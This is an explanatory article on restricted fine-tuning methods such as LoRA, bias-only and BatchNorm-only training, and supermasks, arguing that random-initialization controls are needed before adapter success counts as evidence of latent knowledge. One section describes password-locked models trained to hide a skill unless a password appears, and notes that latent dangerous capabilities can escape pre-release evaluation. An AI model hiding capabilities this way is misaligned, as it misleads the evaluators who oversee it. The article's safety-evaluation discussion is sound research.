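# Random-initialization controls for restricted fine-tuning: when adapter success is evidence of latent knowledge

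## Restricted fine-tuning and the control it needs

Restricted fine-tuning adapts a pretrained neural network to a new task by training a few of its parameters on examples of the task and holding almost all the others fixed. Engineers do this mostly to save memory and storage, but the results are also used as evidence about what knowledge a network contains. The argument is that if a tiny change makes a model good at a task, the change is too small to hold the skill, so the model must have had it already.

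*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion. The resulting model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Success with so few trained parameters makes it tempting to infer that the model already had the knowledge. The paper suggests this as "one theory", in which only the style of the model's answers had to change. The gain from training is either about 15 points or about 4, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in its main results table.

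*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) had drawn a similar conclusion with more confidence. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained under 0.1% of the parameters of BERT, an older language model, plus a small output layer for each task. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the large version of BERT averaged 84.2 this way and 84.1 when they trained all the parameters. They took this to support the view that fine-tuning is "mainly about exposing knowledge" from pretraining, and only secondarily about learning anything new.

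But training a small part of a network can also produce high accuracy when the rest of the network is random. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) reached 82% accuracy on a ten-class image task by training under 1% of a network's parameters and leaving the rest at random values. Ben-Zaken and colleagues cite this finding as related work, but their main experiments use only pretrained networks (two sizes of BERT and the related model RoBERTa). Morris and colleagues did not test a random network either.

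### Weights, bases and adapters

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, usually adds a vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function. Before training, software sets the weights to random numbers, typically drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. This is called random initialization, and a network in this state does no better than guessing. Training then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

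Pretraining is the first and longest round of training, and it uses broad data. BERT, for example, learned to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round on one task. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. A frozen weight is still used in the computation, but training doesn't update it. In restricted fine-tuning, the frozen part is called the base and the small trained part is called the adapter.

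Adapters differ in what they allow training to change. Some only scale and shift the features (the quantities a layer computes). BatchNorm, a standard component of image networks, normalizes each feature using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a coefficient γ and adds an offset β. Training only γ and β can amplify a feature, weaken it or switch it off, which changes the mixture that the next layer receives but not the weights that compute the feature.

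Other adapters change only the biases, the vectors that a layer adds after its matrix multiplication. In a layer that computes Wx + b, this method, called BitFit, trains only b and keeps W fixed.

A binary mask deletes some of a network's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Training determines which weights to delete. A supermask is a mask that makes a network accurate by deleting some of its untrained random weights.

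The most widely used adapter for language models is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It adds a trained product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the frozen d × k matrix, B is a d × r matrix, and A is an r × k matrix. The engineer chooses the rank r and keeps it small, and the constant α scales the added term. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour.

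For a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, B and A have 8,000 entries each, so LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of 1,000,000, or 1.6%. The saving shrinks as the rank grows. At rank 1,000, the two factors together hold 2,000,000 numbers, twice as many as the matrix itself, and their product can equal any 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Hu and colleagues likewise observe that LoRA at full rank roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning. An adapter that large could cancel W₀ and replace it with a new matrix, so its success would be very little evidence of what W₀ contained. One way to see how much an adapter can do by itself is to give it a zero base, a network whose frozen weights are all set to zero.

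Parameter counts are also only a rough measure of size. A mask over the same matrix takes one bit per weight, or a million bits, while the rank-8 LoRA takes 256,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The mask is therefore the larger adapter in bits, even though it doesn't alter any of the weights' values.

### Elicitation and teaching

Latent knowledge is information or skill that a model has before fine-tuning but does not show under simple prompting. Elicitation is training or prompting that brings out this knowledge, while teaching adds knowledge the model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and point out that ordinary measurements do not reveal it, because a model with dormant skill and a model with none can start from the same score and both improve with fine-tuning.

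In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the skill in question. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out skills that only fine-tuning can bring out, which are the ones that matter for restricted fine-tuning. The dictionary example is still relevant, because an adapter might supply a skill instead of bringing out one the model already has.

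Greenblatt and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by hiding a known skill in their models. They trained the models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then fine-tuned them without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. This was clearly elicitation, because the experimenters knew the models already had the skill. Work that fine-tunes away a model's safety training has no deliberately hidden skill to recover, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is not always clear whether such fine-tuning elicits a hidden capability or reintroduces a lost one.

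Whether a skill is latent or newly taught matters for judging what a model can do. Developers test models for dangerous skills before release, but according to *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), people have in numerous cases drawn out latent capabilities, sometimes long after release. Donoway and colleagues argue that someone with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a latent dangerous skill, whereas a skill that needs teaching sets a higher and more predictable barrier. An evaluator who mistakes a latent dangerous skill for an absent one will think the model is safer than it is. An evaluator may also make the opposite error and credit the model with a skill that the adapter learned from the evaluator's own training data.

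It also matters for training strong models on weak supervision, meaning answers from a teacher less able than the student. The hope is that the student already has the skill, so even flawed answers are enough to show it which skill to use. Greenblatt and colleagues saw something like this when they fine-tuned password-locked models on demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B. The students became more accurate than Llama 7B but remained less accurate than they were with the password. If a student had to learn the task from the teacher's answers alone, we would have less reason to expect it to outperform the teacher. Anyone who attributes a student's lead to latent knowledge needs evidence that the student already had that knowledge.

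### The control and the pretraining advantage

Getting the missing evidence requires a second experiment, called a random-initialization control. The experimenter initializes the same architecture with random weights, freezes them, and trains the same adapter in the same way on the same data. The adapter's performance in this control cannot come from pretraining, because the frozen weights were never trained.

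*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends this control for methods that try to explain what happens inside a network, many of which produce plausible explanations even for random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to human emotions. Correcting for the number of statistical tests removes that error. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that look large compared with chance but not with a randomized network. Adapter results can have this problem when researchers compare them only with guessing, or only with the model before fine-tuning.

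The quantity of interest is the pretraining advantage:

pretraining advantage = adapter's score on the pretrained base − adapter's score on the random base

If adapter training yields the same score on the pretrained base as on a randomly initialized one, the adapter's success is not evidence of latent knowledge, because the pretrained weights contributed nothing to the score that random weights did not. The pretrained model may still have latent knowledge of the task, but a different experiment would have to show it. For the adapter's success to support a claim of latent knowledge, the pretrained base must score higher, and how strongly a higher score supports the claim depends on further premises about where the advantage comes from.

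A pretrained model can score far higher than a random one after adaptation. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted both a random and a pretrained copy of Olmo3-7B, an open language model. On GSM8K, the best score was 1.1% for the random copy and 67.6% for the pretrained one. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. These are the best results across several kinds of adaptation, including prompts, training on small subsets of data, and LoRA, so neither difference is a pretraining advantage in the strict sense, which requires the same adapter and training recipe on both copies. Still, the results make it hard to believe that random weights would work as well for arithmetic word problems. The IFEval result also calls for caution. Once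 adapted, a model with no pretraining passed about a quarter of the test, presumably because poor text can satisfy some of the instructions.

The meaning of a 20-point gap between the pretrained and randomly initialized models depends on where their scores fall on the scale, so both should be compared with reference scores. The first is chance, the score from random guessing. Full training from scratch updates all the weights from a random start, which shows what the architecture can learn from the task data without pretraining. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights from their pretrained values and usually gives the highest score achievable in practice. The pretrained model's score without an adapter is also helpful.

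BitFit reports that, for the smaller version of BERT, training the biases gave a GLUE average of 82.4, compared with 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 for a frozen model with only a trained output layer. Training the biases therefore added about 20 points on a pretrained base, but these scores don't show how much it would add on a randomly initialized one. If a random BERT with trained biases also scored near 82, the results would no longer support the claim that fine-tuning exposes existing knowledge, whereas a score of 50 would strengthen that claim considerably.

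### Fixed random features

The idea of computing with random weights is older than deep learning. Frankle and colleagues trace it to the perceptron of the early 1960s, which learned a weighted sum of units that each compared the input with a random vector. In 2009 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed, in theory and in experiments, that weighted sums of random features performed nearly as well as the standard classifiers of the day. Reservoir computing applies the same idea to sequences. A randomly connected recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, processes the input, and only a linear readout of that state is trained. The approach works because a large set of random nonlinear functions of the input is varied enough for some weighted sum of them to come close to the desired answer. Only the weights of the sum are specific to the task. The random part need not have any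 particular values, but it must stay fixed, because the readout is trained on one set of features and fails if they change. Modern adapters put trained parameters inside the network, either in addition to those at its output or instead of them. In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe LoRA on a random base as reservoir computing in which the signal moves through layers instead of through time.

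## Training only scales and biases on random weights

The BatchNorm scales γ and offsets β in most convolutional networks already form a small adapter. Researchers have trained only these parameters in both pretrained and randomly initialized networks. The random networks do well enough that success with a pretrained network is not, by itself, good evidence of latent knowledge.

### What BatchNorm computes

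A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image. Each filter is a grid of weights, and it produces one feature, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. BatchNorm handles each feature separately. During training it works as follows:

1. Collect the feature's values x over a batch of images.
2. Compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. Subtract μ from each value and divide by σ, so that the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
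4. Multiply the result by γ and add β.

In one line:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

The network then usually applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. After training, fixed averages of μ and σ replace the batch's own values.

Suppose the normalized feature follows a normal distribution. With γ = 1 and β = 0, ReLU passes the upper half of the values. Lowering β to −3 turns the feature off for all but about one value in 740. With γ = −1 and β = 0, the feature is active where it used to be below average. With γ = 0, the output is β everywhere, for every image.

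A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output features has 36,864 weights, but its BatchNorm has only 128 trainable numbers, a scale and a bias for each output feature.

BatchNorm's scales (γ) and biases (β) cannot distinguish images by themselves. If the frozen weights are all zero, every filter outputs zero for every image, so BatchNorm outputs the constant β and the network gives every image the same answer. The accuracy reached by training γ and β on a random base therefore depends on the random features.

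A random base with BatchNorm also depends partly on the data. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, analyse networks that split the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. They show that BatchNorm's statistics move these regions to fit the data, even with random weights and before any training. The statistics use the images but not the labels. A random-initialization control that recomputes μ and σ on the task's images also benefits from this fit.

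### Random residual networks

Frankle and colleagues worked mainly with ResNets, convolutional networks in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. They froze every convolution and the final output layer at their random initial values and trained only γ and β, using the usual ResNet settings. They averaged the results over five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

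ResNet-110, a network with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters, reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all its parameters were trained. When only its 8,300 BatchNorm scales and biases (0.48% of the total) were trained and the other weights stayed at their random initial values, it reached 69.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Accuracy rose with the number of random features. A 14-layer ResNet reached 48%. Deepening it to 866 layers raised accuracy to 82%, while widening the 14-layer version by a factor of 32 raised it to 73%. Adding depth improved accuracy more than adding width for a similar number of BatchNorm parameters. A 434-layer network with 32,500 of these parameters scored 7 points higher than the widest network, which had 35,800.

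ImageNet was much harder. The usual measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, and chance is 0.5%. A 50-layer ResNet reached 17% and a 200-layer one 32%. With a thousand classes, the frozen random output layer might have been limiting accuracy, so Frankle and colleagues also trained that layer together with BatchNorm. Top-5 accuracy rose to as much as 57%, and top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess, to 32%. Training only the output layer of the 200-layer network gave 2.7% top-5 accuracy, even though that layer has about two million parameters, more than ten times as many as BatchNorm. Training an output layer on a deep network's random features works badly unless training can also adjust the features within the network.

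Drawing the random weights from a uniform distribution, reducing them to two values, or making them orthogonal had no discernible effect on accuracy. The adapter's starting values mattered a little more. Starting every γ and β at 1 raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy to 84% and the best ImageNet top-5 accuracy to 37%. VGG networks, which have no shortcut connections, reached 57% to 61% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% to 93% under full training.

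None of these networks was pretrained, so the experiments show how high a random base can score, but not how much pretraining adds. If training only the BatchNorm parameters of a pretrained ResNet gave 80% on a ten-class image task, there would be little reason to credit pretraining, since a deep enough random ResNet can do as well.

### The same number of parameters elsewhere

The deepest CIFAR-10 network, with 866 layers, had about 65,000 trainable BatchNorm parameters, roughly a third of the total parameter count of the 14-layer ResNet. To test whether any 65,000 parameters would have worked, Frankle and colleagues froze γ and β and instead trained two randomly chosen weights in each convolutional channel. This control changes the adapter while keeping the random base, unlike a random-initialization control, which changes the base.

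Accuracy fell to 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% top-5 on ImageNet, compared with 82% and 32% when training γ and β. (The paper elsewhere puts the CIFAR-10 shortfall at 17 to 21 points, less than the 26-point difference between these figures.) Matching γ and β on CIFAR-10 required training 8 random weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones, or four to eight times as many parameters.

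The position of the parameters explains this. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 features has 576 weights. Changing two of them alters the filter's output slightly, but changing γ can amplify, reverse or remove the whole feature. Two adapters with the same parameter count can differ by more than 20 points on the same random base, so a small count alone doesn't show that an adapter was too weak to learn the task itself.

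The number of trainable parameters still matters. Frankle and colleagues got 25% top-5 accuracy from the 101-layer ImageNet network by training only its 105,000 BatchNorm parameters. When they froze BatchNorm and instead trained the output layer and the few convolutions on the network's shortcuts, about 2.7 million parameters in total, accuracy was 35%.

They also trained small ResNets in the ordinary way, choosing sizes so that each had about as many parameters in total as a large network had in BatchNorm. The small networks did better than the large ones trained only on BatchNorm, by 5 to 10 points at best. The same comparison gives a useful reference score for adapters in general. If a small network with as many parameters as the adapter can learn the task from the same data, the adapter's success does not require the base to have had any prior knowledge of the task.

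### Features that training switches off

Training only γ and β drives many of the scales almost to zero. In ResNet-110, 27% of the γ values ended up smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, and in the 101-layer ImageNet network 33% did. The shares were 4% and 5% under full training. In the VGG networks, 44% to 48% of the scales ended up near zero.

A small γ might still matter, so Frankle and colleagues set all of these values to exactly zero, and accuracy did not change. This removed between 24% and 38% of the features, depending on the network. When they trained only BatchNorm, 28% to 39% of the ReLU outputs were zero more than 99% of the time. Under full training, that share was at most 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

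Many of the scales that stayed large were negative (25% of all γ values in ResNet-110, compared with about 5% under full training). Training therefore works partly by reversing features, as well as by removing them.

Frankle and colleagues conclude that learning which random features to ignore is an important part of training. Supermasks make a similar selection by deleting individual random weights. The zeroing test is not strong enough evidence for that conclusion, because it shows that the network could do without the features by the end of training, but not that removing them had raised accuracy. The training recipe also included weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, so the scale of a useless feature would shrink even if the feature did no harm. A direct test would keep every γ away from zero and measure how much accuracy falls.

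### Pretrained and random networks side by side

Two earlier studies trained BatchNorm on random networks. In *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018) froze different parts of image networks at random values and trained the rest, usually for only ten passes through the data. One of the networks was a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. With only γ and β trained, the DenseNet reached 60.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet reached 30.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they reached 16.06% and 3.76%.

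Frankle and colleagues reached 80% and 70% on CIFAR-10 with similar numbers of BatchNorm parameters. They used different architectures, but they also trained for 160 passes, and the earlier study's short training probably explains much of the gap. Stopping a random-initialization control too early will therefore make the random base look worse than it is and the advantage of pretraining look larger.

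Rosenfeld and Tsotsos also tested a version of the zero base with a different adapter. They trained a few complete filters in each layer and set the rest to zero, which in effect removes them. A ResNet with a single trained filter per layer still scored around 45% on CIFAR-10. Unlike γ and β, complete filters can process an image without the base.

Mudrarkarta, Sandler and colleagues (2018) compared a pretrained base with a random one in *K for the Price of 1*. They wanted to store one network on a phone and adapt it to many tasks with a small "patch" of scales and biases for each. The pretrained base was MobileNetV2, a compact image network trained to detect objects in photographs from the COCO dataset. They adapted both this network and a randomly initialized MobileNetV2 to classify ImageNet images. The scores below are top-1 accuracies, for which chance is 0.1%, and the last column is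 the difference between the two bases.

| Trained part | Trained parameters | Pretrained base | Random base | Pretraining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales and biases | 34,000 | 6.4% | 2.3% | 4.1 points |
| Last layer | 1.31 million | 29.2% | 0% | 29.2 points |
| Scales, biases and last layer | 1.35 million | 47.8% | 20% | 27.8 points |
| All parameters | 3.5 million | 71.8% | 71.8% | 0 points |

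Training only the last layer gave 29.2% accuracy on pretrained features and essentially zero on random ones, so pretraining clearly helped. Since the last layer can only take weighted sums of its inputs, the pretrained features must have carried information about ImageNet classes in a form that the random features did not.

Adding scales and biases to the last layer raised accuracy by 18.6 points on the pretrained base, from 29.2% to 47.8%, and by 20 points on the random one, from zero. The similar gain on random weights makes it hard to argue that the patch brought out hidden knowledge in the pretrained base. The comparison is imperfect because the two bases started from different levels, and a 20-point gain from zero may not mean the same as an 18.6-point gain from 29.2%.

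Training only the scales and biases of the pretrained base reached just 6.4%, because the last layer was still random and frozen. Training the last layer reached 29.2%, so the base held a good deal of relevant information. A low score after restricted fine-tuning can therefore mean that the adapter could not use what the base contained.

When Mudrarkarta and colleagues trained all the parameters, the difference disappeared. ImageNet has 1.3 million images, enough to learn the task without pretraining. The learning rate may also have affected the differences in the other rows. In their transfer experiments, accuracy with small adapters rose as they increased the learning rate, so a rate that suits only one base would distort the comparison. They give no random-base scores for their strongest transfer results, which came from adapting a larger network, Inception V3, to flowers, cars and aircraft.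 On cars, training the last layer gave 55% and training the scales and biases as well gave 81%, but without a random-base score we cannot tell how much of that gain depended on pretraining.

Mudrarkarta and colleagues also explain why changes inside the network can separate images that a last layer cannot. The frozen layers may map two very different kinds of image to the same point in feature space. The last layer then receives identical numbers for both, so it cannot separate them. Changing a bias earlier in the network can map them to different points. In a toy network with four layers and a single input, outputs between 0.2 and 0.4 came from four separate ranges of the input. Lowering one bias reduced the four ranges to three, then two, then one, and finally none.

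### Biases alone

Bias-only training, the method used in BitFit, leaves the scales fixed and adjusts one number per unit. The main BitFit experiments did not include a randomly initialized base model. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues studied bias-only training on random weights in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), partly because neuroscientists suspect that brains adapt in a similar way, by changing the steady input to neurons without changing the connections between them.

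Their main theorem is about a network with one hidden layer:

y = Σᵢ Aᵢ φ(Bᵢx + bᵢ)

Here x is the input, Bᵢ holds the weights into hidden unit i, Aᵢ holds the weights out of it, bᵢ is its bias, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The experimenter draws every entry of A and B at random from an interval, freezes them, and adjusts only the biases. Williams and colleagues prove that choosing the biases is enough to approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, there is a finite width at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, some choice of biases keeps the network within ε of the function everywhere on that set.

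The proof uses biases to switch off unneeded units. A classical theorem guarantees that some ordinary network of modest size, with all its weights chosen freely, approximates the desired function. A random hidden layer that is wide enough, which means much wider than that network, will almost certainly contain a group of units whose weights are close to the network's. The proof gives every unit outside the group a very negative bias, so that its ReLU always outputs zero. The output then depends only on the matching group, which computes nearly the same function as the ordinary network.

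Relying on chance to find a match is extremely inefficient, because all the weights in the group must be right at once. Williams and colleagues work out an example for a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. Their bound requires at least 8.34 trillion random units to match this network within 0.05 per parameter, with a 10% chance of failure. They say the bound massively overestimates what is needed in practice, and they present the theorem as a proof that a sufficient width exists.

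Their experiments needed far less. They used the same random weights, in a network with 32,000 hidden units, for seven tasks and trained a separate set of biases for each. The tasks were to classify small grey images of handwritten digits, clothing, or characters from several scripts, with ten classes in each task. Bias training did about as well as training the whole network on most tasks, and was significantly worse only on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters. The 32,000 biases made up roughly 0.13% of the network's about 25 million parameters.

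BitFit trained under 0.1% of BERT's parameters, a similar share, so the small share alone does not establish that BERT's pretrained weights already contained the skill. But the random-network results do not show that a random BERT with trained biases would match a pretrained one. Classifying small grayscale images is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, the random network had a very wide hidden layer, and the theorem does not cover transformers such as BERT.

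Williams and colleagues also tested whether trained biases work by switching hidden units on or off. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they compared bias training with training a mask that turns whole units on or off, using the same 10,000 random units. Bias training reached 93.4% accuracy and the mask 91.9%. The mask kept about 4,500 units on, while under bias training about 6,200 units still varied noticeably between images. These two sets of units overlapped more than chance would predict, but less than the sets from two separate mask runs. Switching therefore explains part of what the biases do, but they also make finer adjustments that a mask cannot.

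A second theorem extends the result to recurrent networks over any finite stretch of time. In experiments, Williams and colleagues trained the biases of a random recurrent network to produce a particular oscillation, and varied the gain, which sets the typical size of the random recurrent weights. Training succeeded only when the gain was at least 1. Below that, the network produced the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters succeeded at every gain tested. BatchNorm rescales each feature to a standard size, which may be why the distribution of the random weights made so little difference to the ResNets. Without normalization, a random base can fail just because its weights are too small, and an experimenter could mistake that failure for an advantage of pretraining.

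Bias training can also be slow. In a task where a recurrent network moves a simulated arm to a target, bias training took about 10,000 passes through the training targets, while full training of a network with the same number of trainable parameters took about 1,000.

### How wide the random network must be

Theorems about scales need smaller random networks, because a scale can do more than switch a feature off. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves one for any fully connected ReLU target network with l layers of width d. If a random network has 2l layers whose widths alternate between d² and d, then with probability 1 some choice of scales and offsets makes it compute exactly the same function as the target on all inputs of norm at most 1.

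To see where d² comes from, take one layer of the target, with a d × d weight matrix M. Replace it with two random layers, W₁ leading into N hidden units and W₂ leading out of them, and give hidden unit k the scale γₖ. Ignoring ReLU for a moment, the two layers together multiply the input by a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is

Σₖ γₖ (W₂)ᵢₖ (W₁)ₖⱼ

Setting each entry equal to Mᵢⱼ gives d² equations. The random weights are known, so the equations are linear in the unknown scales, and with N = d² there are as many unknowns as equations. The difficult part of the proof is showing that random weights almost never make these equations redundant. ReLU is easy to handle because a large enough offset keeps every hidden unit positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the next offset subtracts the added constant.

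For d = 2, the target layer has four weights, and four random hidden units are enough. For d = 1,000, it has a million weights, and the random layer needs a million units. The two random matrices then contain two billion weights in total to reproduce one million. Giannou and colleagues reduce the number of weights or the width in several ways. Setting most of the random weights to zero reduces the total to roughly √d times the size of the target, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the target's matrices have a low rank r, the width needs to grow only by a factor of about r, so rank 8 and d = 1,000 require about 8,000 units. With shortcut connections, the random network can be as narrow as the target if it is much deeper.

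Although the random network supplies many features, the number of trained scales in the basic construction is of the same order as the number of weights in the target. The theorem therefore does not show that a small adapter can turn random weights into an arbitrary large network. This result is consistent with the comparison in which small, fully trained ResNets did somewhat better than large random ones with the same number of trainable parameters.

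*Batch normalization is sufficient for universal function approximation in CNNs* (Burkholz, 2024) proves a similar result for convolutional networks, with and without shortcuts. Training the normalization parameters is sufficient if there are at least as many random features as the target has weights. By that standard, copying a single layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output features would take 36,864 random features, but the widest layers in the standard CIFAR-10 ResNets have only 64. Burkholz also argues that the construction can explain why switching off whole neurons is sometimes useful, which supports the role that Frankle and colleagues gave to near-zero scales.

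These proofs show which functions the adapter can produce at some setting of its parameters, and Giannou and colleagues state that their theorems do not involve training. Burkholz used enough random features to reproduce target networks exactly, and the resulting networks outperformed those whose BatchNorm parameters came from ordinary training. A low score in a random-initialization control may therefore mean only that training failed to find a good setting of the adapter. If pretrained weights make good settings easier to find, the pretraining advantage will reflect that as well as any knowledge of the task.

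## Learning which random weights to keep

Scales and biases act on a whole feature at once, while a binary mask deletes single weights. If a network computes f(x; W) from an input x and weights W, the masked network computes

f(x; W ⊙ M)

where M has the same shape as W but contains only zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With W = (0.7, −0.2, 0.5) and M = (1, 0, 1), the network uses 0.7 and 0.5 and ignores −0.2.

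A good mask can bring a random network close to the accuracy of a fully trained one. Masking looks less like learning than any other adapter does, because every weight that the network still uses keeps its original value.

### Masks copied from a trained network

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across supermasks while studying a procedure by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. The procedure trains a network, deletes the weights that ended up small, returns the others to their random starting values, and trains again. The smaller network often does as well as the full one, and Frankle and Carbin called it a winning lottery ticket.

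Zhou and colleagues tested the smaller network before its second round of training and got nearly 40% accuracy on the MNIST digits. They had expected about 10%, the same as guessing, because its weights were all random. Keeping only weights that had ended up large without changing sign raised accuracy to 80% on MNIST and gave 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign raised the best scores to 86% and 41%.

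Making these simple masks requires training all the weights first, because the rule for what to delete uses their final values. Zhou and colleagues point out that only the mask carries information from the training run back to the random network. Their explanation is that many of the deleted weights were moving toward zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them in the same direction.

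### Training the mask itself

Gradient descent works by making small changes, and an entry that must be 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount. Zhou and colleagues solved this by giving each weight a continuous number m and converting it into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

At each training step, the program keeps the weight with probability p, which depends on m, and deletes it otherwise. The weight stays half the time when m = 0 and 88% of the time when m = 2. Training adjusts m but doesn't change the weight's value.

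Masks trained this way reached 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Training the weights of the same two networks normally gave 97.7% and 75.4%. Much of the gap arose because a layer that loses half its weights produces smaller outputs. Zhou and colleagues compensated by multiplying each layer's weights by the ratio of total weights to kept weights in that layer. The MNIST network then reached 97.8%, and a six-layer convolutional network reached 76.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% when they trained its weights.

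Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random sampling was limiting accuracy. A large network will almost never draw the same mask twice, so the gradients are noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and uses the highest-scoring k% of weights in each layer instead of sampling them.

Choosing the top k% creates a new difficulty. A slight change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup uses a trick called the straight-through estimator: it applies the selection when computing the network's output, but computes gradients as if the score itself had multiplied the weight. For a weight w that connects unit u to unit v, the update is

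s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z

Here s is the weight's score, α is the learning rate, L is the loss (the error that training reduces), I is the total input to v, and Z is the output of u. Training also updates the scores of deleted weights, so those weights can return.

Suppose a unit has two incoming weights and may keep one:

1. The weight 0.5 has a score of 0.60, so the network keeps it. The weight −0.4 has a score of 0.55, so the network deletes it. Both sending units output 1, and the unit's total input is 0.5.
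2. The gradient ∂L/∂I is 2, which means that a lower input would reduce the loss.
3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first score becomes 0.60 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.50.
4. The second becomes 0.55 − 0.1 × 2 × (−0.4) = 0.63.
5. The second weight now has the higher score and replaces the first. The unit's input falls from 0.5 to −0.4.

Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap like this lowers the loss on the current batch of examples, provided the loss is smooth enough and the unit's input changes only a little. In the example, the input changes by 0.9, which may be too large for the proof to apply. Swaps are all or nothing, so they can't be made smaller to meet this condition, which weakens the guarantee in practice.

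### Large image networks

Ramanujan and colleagues used small networks with two to eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Masks came closer to matching full training as the random networks got deeper or wider. When the six-layer network was wide enough, a mask that kept half the weights did as well as training every weight in the same network.

The best masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. If the mask keeps every weight, there is nothing to choose and the output is random. Accuracy also rose when they widened the network while holding the number of kept weights constant, so the gain came from having more random weights to choose from.

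For ImageNet they kept 30% of the weights and did not train anything else, not even the BatchNorm parameters or the first and last layers. The table gives top-1 accuracy for weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and for weights that differ only in sign within each layer.

| Random network | Weights kept | Mask on bell-shaped weights | Mask on equal-sized weights | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
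| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.7% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.2% | 72.3% | not given |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 68.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

A fully trained ResNet-34 has 21.8 million weights and scores 73.3%. The masked Wide ResNet-50 matched that score with slightly fewer weights, all of them random. Frankle and colleagues got at most 32% on ImageNet by training BatchNorm and the output layer of a random ResNet, so what a random base can do depends heavily on the choice of adapter.

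The distribution of the random weights also matters when training a mask, although it made no discernible difference when training BatchNorm. Using weights of equal magnitude added 5 to 7 points on ImageNet, and two other common distributions did much worse on CIFAR-10. Badly chosen random weights could therefore lower the control's accuracy by several points.

### A random transformer that translates

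In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied edge-popup to translation. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with six layers to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation. In their main experiments, they generated only one random layer and reused it repeatedly, training a different mask for each use.

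BLEU measures translation quality by overlap with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. With every weight random, the masked transformer scored 29.45 BLEU on a small German–English dataset and 17.29 on a larger English–German one. Fully trained transformers scored 34.66 and 27.51, so the masked transformer reached 85% of the trained score on the small dataset but only 63% on the large one.

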